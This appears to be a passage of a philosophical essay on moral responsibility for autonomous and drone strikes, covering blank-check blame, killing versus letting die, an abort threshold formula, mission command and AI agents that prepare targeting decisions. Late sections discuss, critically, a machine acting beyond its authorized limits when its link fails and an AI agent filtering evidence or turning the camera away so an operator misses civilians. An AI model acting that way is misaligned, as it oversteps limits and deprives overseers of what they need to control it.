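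This reply is convincing when the weapon's limits are known. It is less convincing when a carefully tested system fails in a way nobody foresaw, because the commander took no unreasonable risk. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility for such cases. Someone of sufficiently high standing would agree in advance to answer for whatever the machine did, even if that agreement were their only connection to the harm.

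Volunteering to take the blame doesn't make someone deserve it, just as confessing doesn't make an innocent person guilty. Having such a volunteer might still be useful. A general who had to answer for every strike by a new munition would have a strong reason to ask beforehand how late an operator could abort one, and relatives of anyone killed would know whom to ask for an explanation. But punishing that general for an unforeseeable fault would be unfair.

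Another reply is to accept that some deaths will have no culprit and make institutions answer for the harm. In Matthias's Mars example, society bears the loss collectively, as it does through taxes and insurance for other accidents that are nobody's fault. A government could compensate the families in the courtyard, publish what happened and fix what went wrong without finding anyone to punish. This is better for the families than convicting a sensor operator who had no real chance to act.

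Compensation without an explanation would not answer Sparrow's objection, because relatives are entitled to know why someone died. An institution can explain the death if it keeps good records and is willing to release them, but armed forces are often unwilling. Sparrow's allowance for accidents also limits how much an institution can excuse. If planners know that a system will pick a wrong target about once in ten attempts, the next wrong target is a result they have accepted, and they should be able to say who accepted it.

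### Failing to stop a strike

Someone whose only power is to halt an attack can fail only by not halting it. If killing is worse than letting die, as many people think, an operator who lets a strike continue might be less to blame than one who fires.

The philosopher James Rachels challenged this view in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975) with two invented cases. In one, a man drowns his young cousin in the bath to gain an inheritance. In the other, a man comes in with the same plan, but the child slips and hits his head, and the man watches him drown. The second man only lets the child die, but hardly anyone thinks better of him. Critics reply that the two men's equally wicked motives may hide a difference between killing and letting die that matters in other cases.

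The operator who released the missile has an even weaker claim to have merely let people die, having created the danger and still being able to control it. A driver who sees a child on the road and doesn't brake has run the child over, even if the road was empty when the car set off. Someone who monitors a munition that another person launched didn't create the danger, but accepted the job of stopping it when necessary, and so has a duty to act, much as a lifeguard has a duty that other swimmers don't.

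The difference between firing and failing to abort matters more as evidence of intent than in itself. Someone who fires has usually chosen to. An operator who doesn't abort may have decided to let people die, but may also have missed them, frozen or waited for a colleague to speak. A recording of the targeting laser holding still is consistent with all of these explanations. Until other evidence shows what the operator saw, it is therefore fair to presume less about someone who failed to stop a strike than about someone who fired knowing who was there.

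### Does caution justify a low threshold for aborting?

A person who can only abort strikes can prevent a wrongful one but can't order a strike on a target that the software missed, so the only error they can add is to stop a sound attack. Suppose five people watch a strike, and each has an even chance of noticing civilians and a 2 per cent chance of aborting a sound attack by mistake. If they judge independently, at least one will notice the civilians about 97 per cent of the time, but they will also stop nearly 10 per cent of sound attacks. Both figures would probably be lower in practice, because people watching the same video tend to make the same mistakes.

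Engineers sometimes choose such a bias on purpose. Matthias describes a program for diagnosing lung cancer that was designed to assume cancer when in doubt, because a missed tumour is more dangerous than a false alarm. False alarms still cause distress and expense, but the patient who suffers one is also the person the caution protects. In war, aborting a strike may spare a family in a courtyard while soldiers or people in another town are harmed as a result.

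How much doubt should be enough depends on the two costs. Let *p* be the chance that the target is wrong, *H* the number of people whom a wrongful strike would kill, and *C* the number who would die on average because a sound strike had not gone ahead. Stopping saves more lives than it costs when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

Suppose the missile is still on the drone, and the crew is unsure whether the truck carries rockets or a farmer's family of two. If it is a parked rocket truck that the crew can probably find again, aborting might lead to 0.1 deaths on average. The operator should abort if the chance of a mistake exceeds about 5 per cent. If the crew thinks the truck is firing at a platoon and that two soldiers would die because of an abort, the threshold rises to 50 per cent.

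This calculation gives a soldier's life and a civilian's equal weight. Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that soldiers must accept some extra risk to avoid killing civilians. A commander who therefore gave a soldier's death half the weight of a civilian's would lower the threshold in the platoon case to 33 per cent. Soldiers could fairly object that they didn't choose the war either. The weighting makes little difference in the parked truck case, where the threshold is already low.

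Some officers think that public debate underrates the harm that holding back can do. Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, warns in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that restrictions on these weapons could put more lives at risk. He argues that attacking faster can end a war sooner and reduce casualties on both sides. He is arguing against bans rather than aborts, and his claims about future weapons assume that engineers will design them well. He also points out that uncrewed aircraft can stay over a target for a long time, so their operators can take as long as they need to be sure. This supports a low threshold for aborting a drone strike, since waiting puts no pilot in danger.

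A commander may be able to avoid part of the choice by using a weapon that harms fewer bystanders. When Deptula commanded the force that patrolled the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, Iraqi troops placed air defences near sites protected by the law of war, so he had crews attack the air defences with bombs that contained no explosive. Using such a weapon lowers *H*, so the commander can accept more doubt without accepting more expected deaths.

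A low threshold is therefore justified for the parked truck before release, but not as a rule for every strike.

The threshold for aborting also affects whether blame is fair. If an armed force tells operators to abort whenever they have a serious doubt, and never punishes honest mistakes, an operator who has such a doubt and stays silent has little excuse. But a force that reprimands operators for aborts that turn out to be unnecessary shares the blame when they stay silent.

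### Command instead of control

Two papers from 2026 argue against locating human responsibility at the moment of attack. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) would replace continuous control of machines with a relationship modelled on *mission command*. In this philosophy, which goes back to the Prussian army, a commander sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to carry out the task. The term "meaningful human command" comes from a paper by Kate Devitt (2023), who suggested detailed instructions written in advance, like those patients leave for their doctors.

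The proposal is fairer because it places responsibility on the person who decided what the machine was for and how much risk to accept, instead of on an operator with a failing radio link. It also suits jammed drones, which often cannot be controlled at the last moment. Hepworth and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons do not create a responsibility gap, because a chain of human decisions always leads to their use.

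Such a chain doesn't show that anyone in it deserves blame for a particular death. In ordinary mission command, a lieutenant who exceeds the captain's orders can be disciplined. A machine that does the same can't be held accountable, so either the commander takes all the blame or some of it falls on no one.

The paper's own example shows the difficulty. A robot vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital, with orders to notify the commander and recommend a course of action if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7 per cent. The vehicle's message fails to get through, but it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves the detour partway through. Hepworth and colleagues present this as the vehicle using initiative to serve the commander's intent.

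For an ambulance, that may be the right result. Suppose a commander orders an armed drone to stop the rockets, but to get approval before attacking if anyone is within 50 metres. The link fails, two people are beside the truck, and the drone's software ranks stopping the rockets above getting approval. If it then attacks, approval a minute later would not help them. Hepworth and colleagues require tested behaviour and clear limits on what the machine may do. A version for weapons would also need some limits that the machine may never relax, whatever it infers about the commander's purpose. With such limits, command could protect people in the courtyard better than a control that nobody can use in time.

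### AI agents that frame the choice

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, doubts that people keep much responsibility at either point if AI agents prepare the decision. These agents are programs, built on language models, that plan their own steps and use other tools. A commander might ask one to find out which of several trucks is carrying a hostage. The agent decides which cameras to use, which reports to rely on, how to resolve contradictions and when to consult a person. It may also change its priorities because of information stored from an earlier mission. Davidovic says it is unclear how far armed forces have got with such uses, but cites American plans to develop agents for managing battles.

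Davidovic argues that human judgment counts only if it helps to explain the outcome. Suppose a police officer tells a prosecutor that the suspect owns the right kind of gun and was seen nearby, but leaves out video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor signs the charge, but the officer's omission is the main reason for the wrongful charge. She concludes that if an agent selects the evidence for a strike, a commander's final approval is "little more than window-dressing".

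Commanders have always relied on evidence that somebody else selected, so selection alone can't make their judgment worthless. Davidovic could answer that a human analyst can explain and defend the selection, while an agent's reasons may be impossible to recover. That is a good reason to doubt a person's approval of the agent's chosen target, but a weaker reason to doubt the power to abort, which often rests on new evidence. If the alibi witness comes to the prosecutor before the trial, a prosecutor who goes ahead anyway can no longer blame the police. Similarly, an operator who sees two people enter the courtyard on live video has evidence that the agent did not select, and if those people survive, it is because of the operator's decision.

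This answer fails if the agent also controls the camera. It might treat the courtyard as settled and turn the drone towards the next truck just before the two people walk in. The operator would still have the authority and the means to abort, but would see no reason to. Davidovic recommends safeguards that a language model doesn't interpret, and limits on how far human judgment may be from the outcome. A suitable safeguard for a strike like this would be a live view of the target that lasts until the missile lands and that the agent can't filter or redirect. Without that view, it would be unfair to blame the operator for not stopping the strike.
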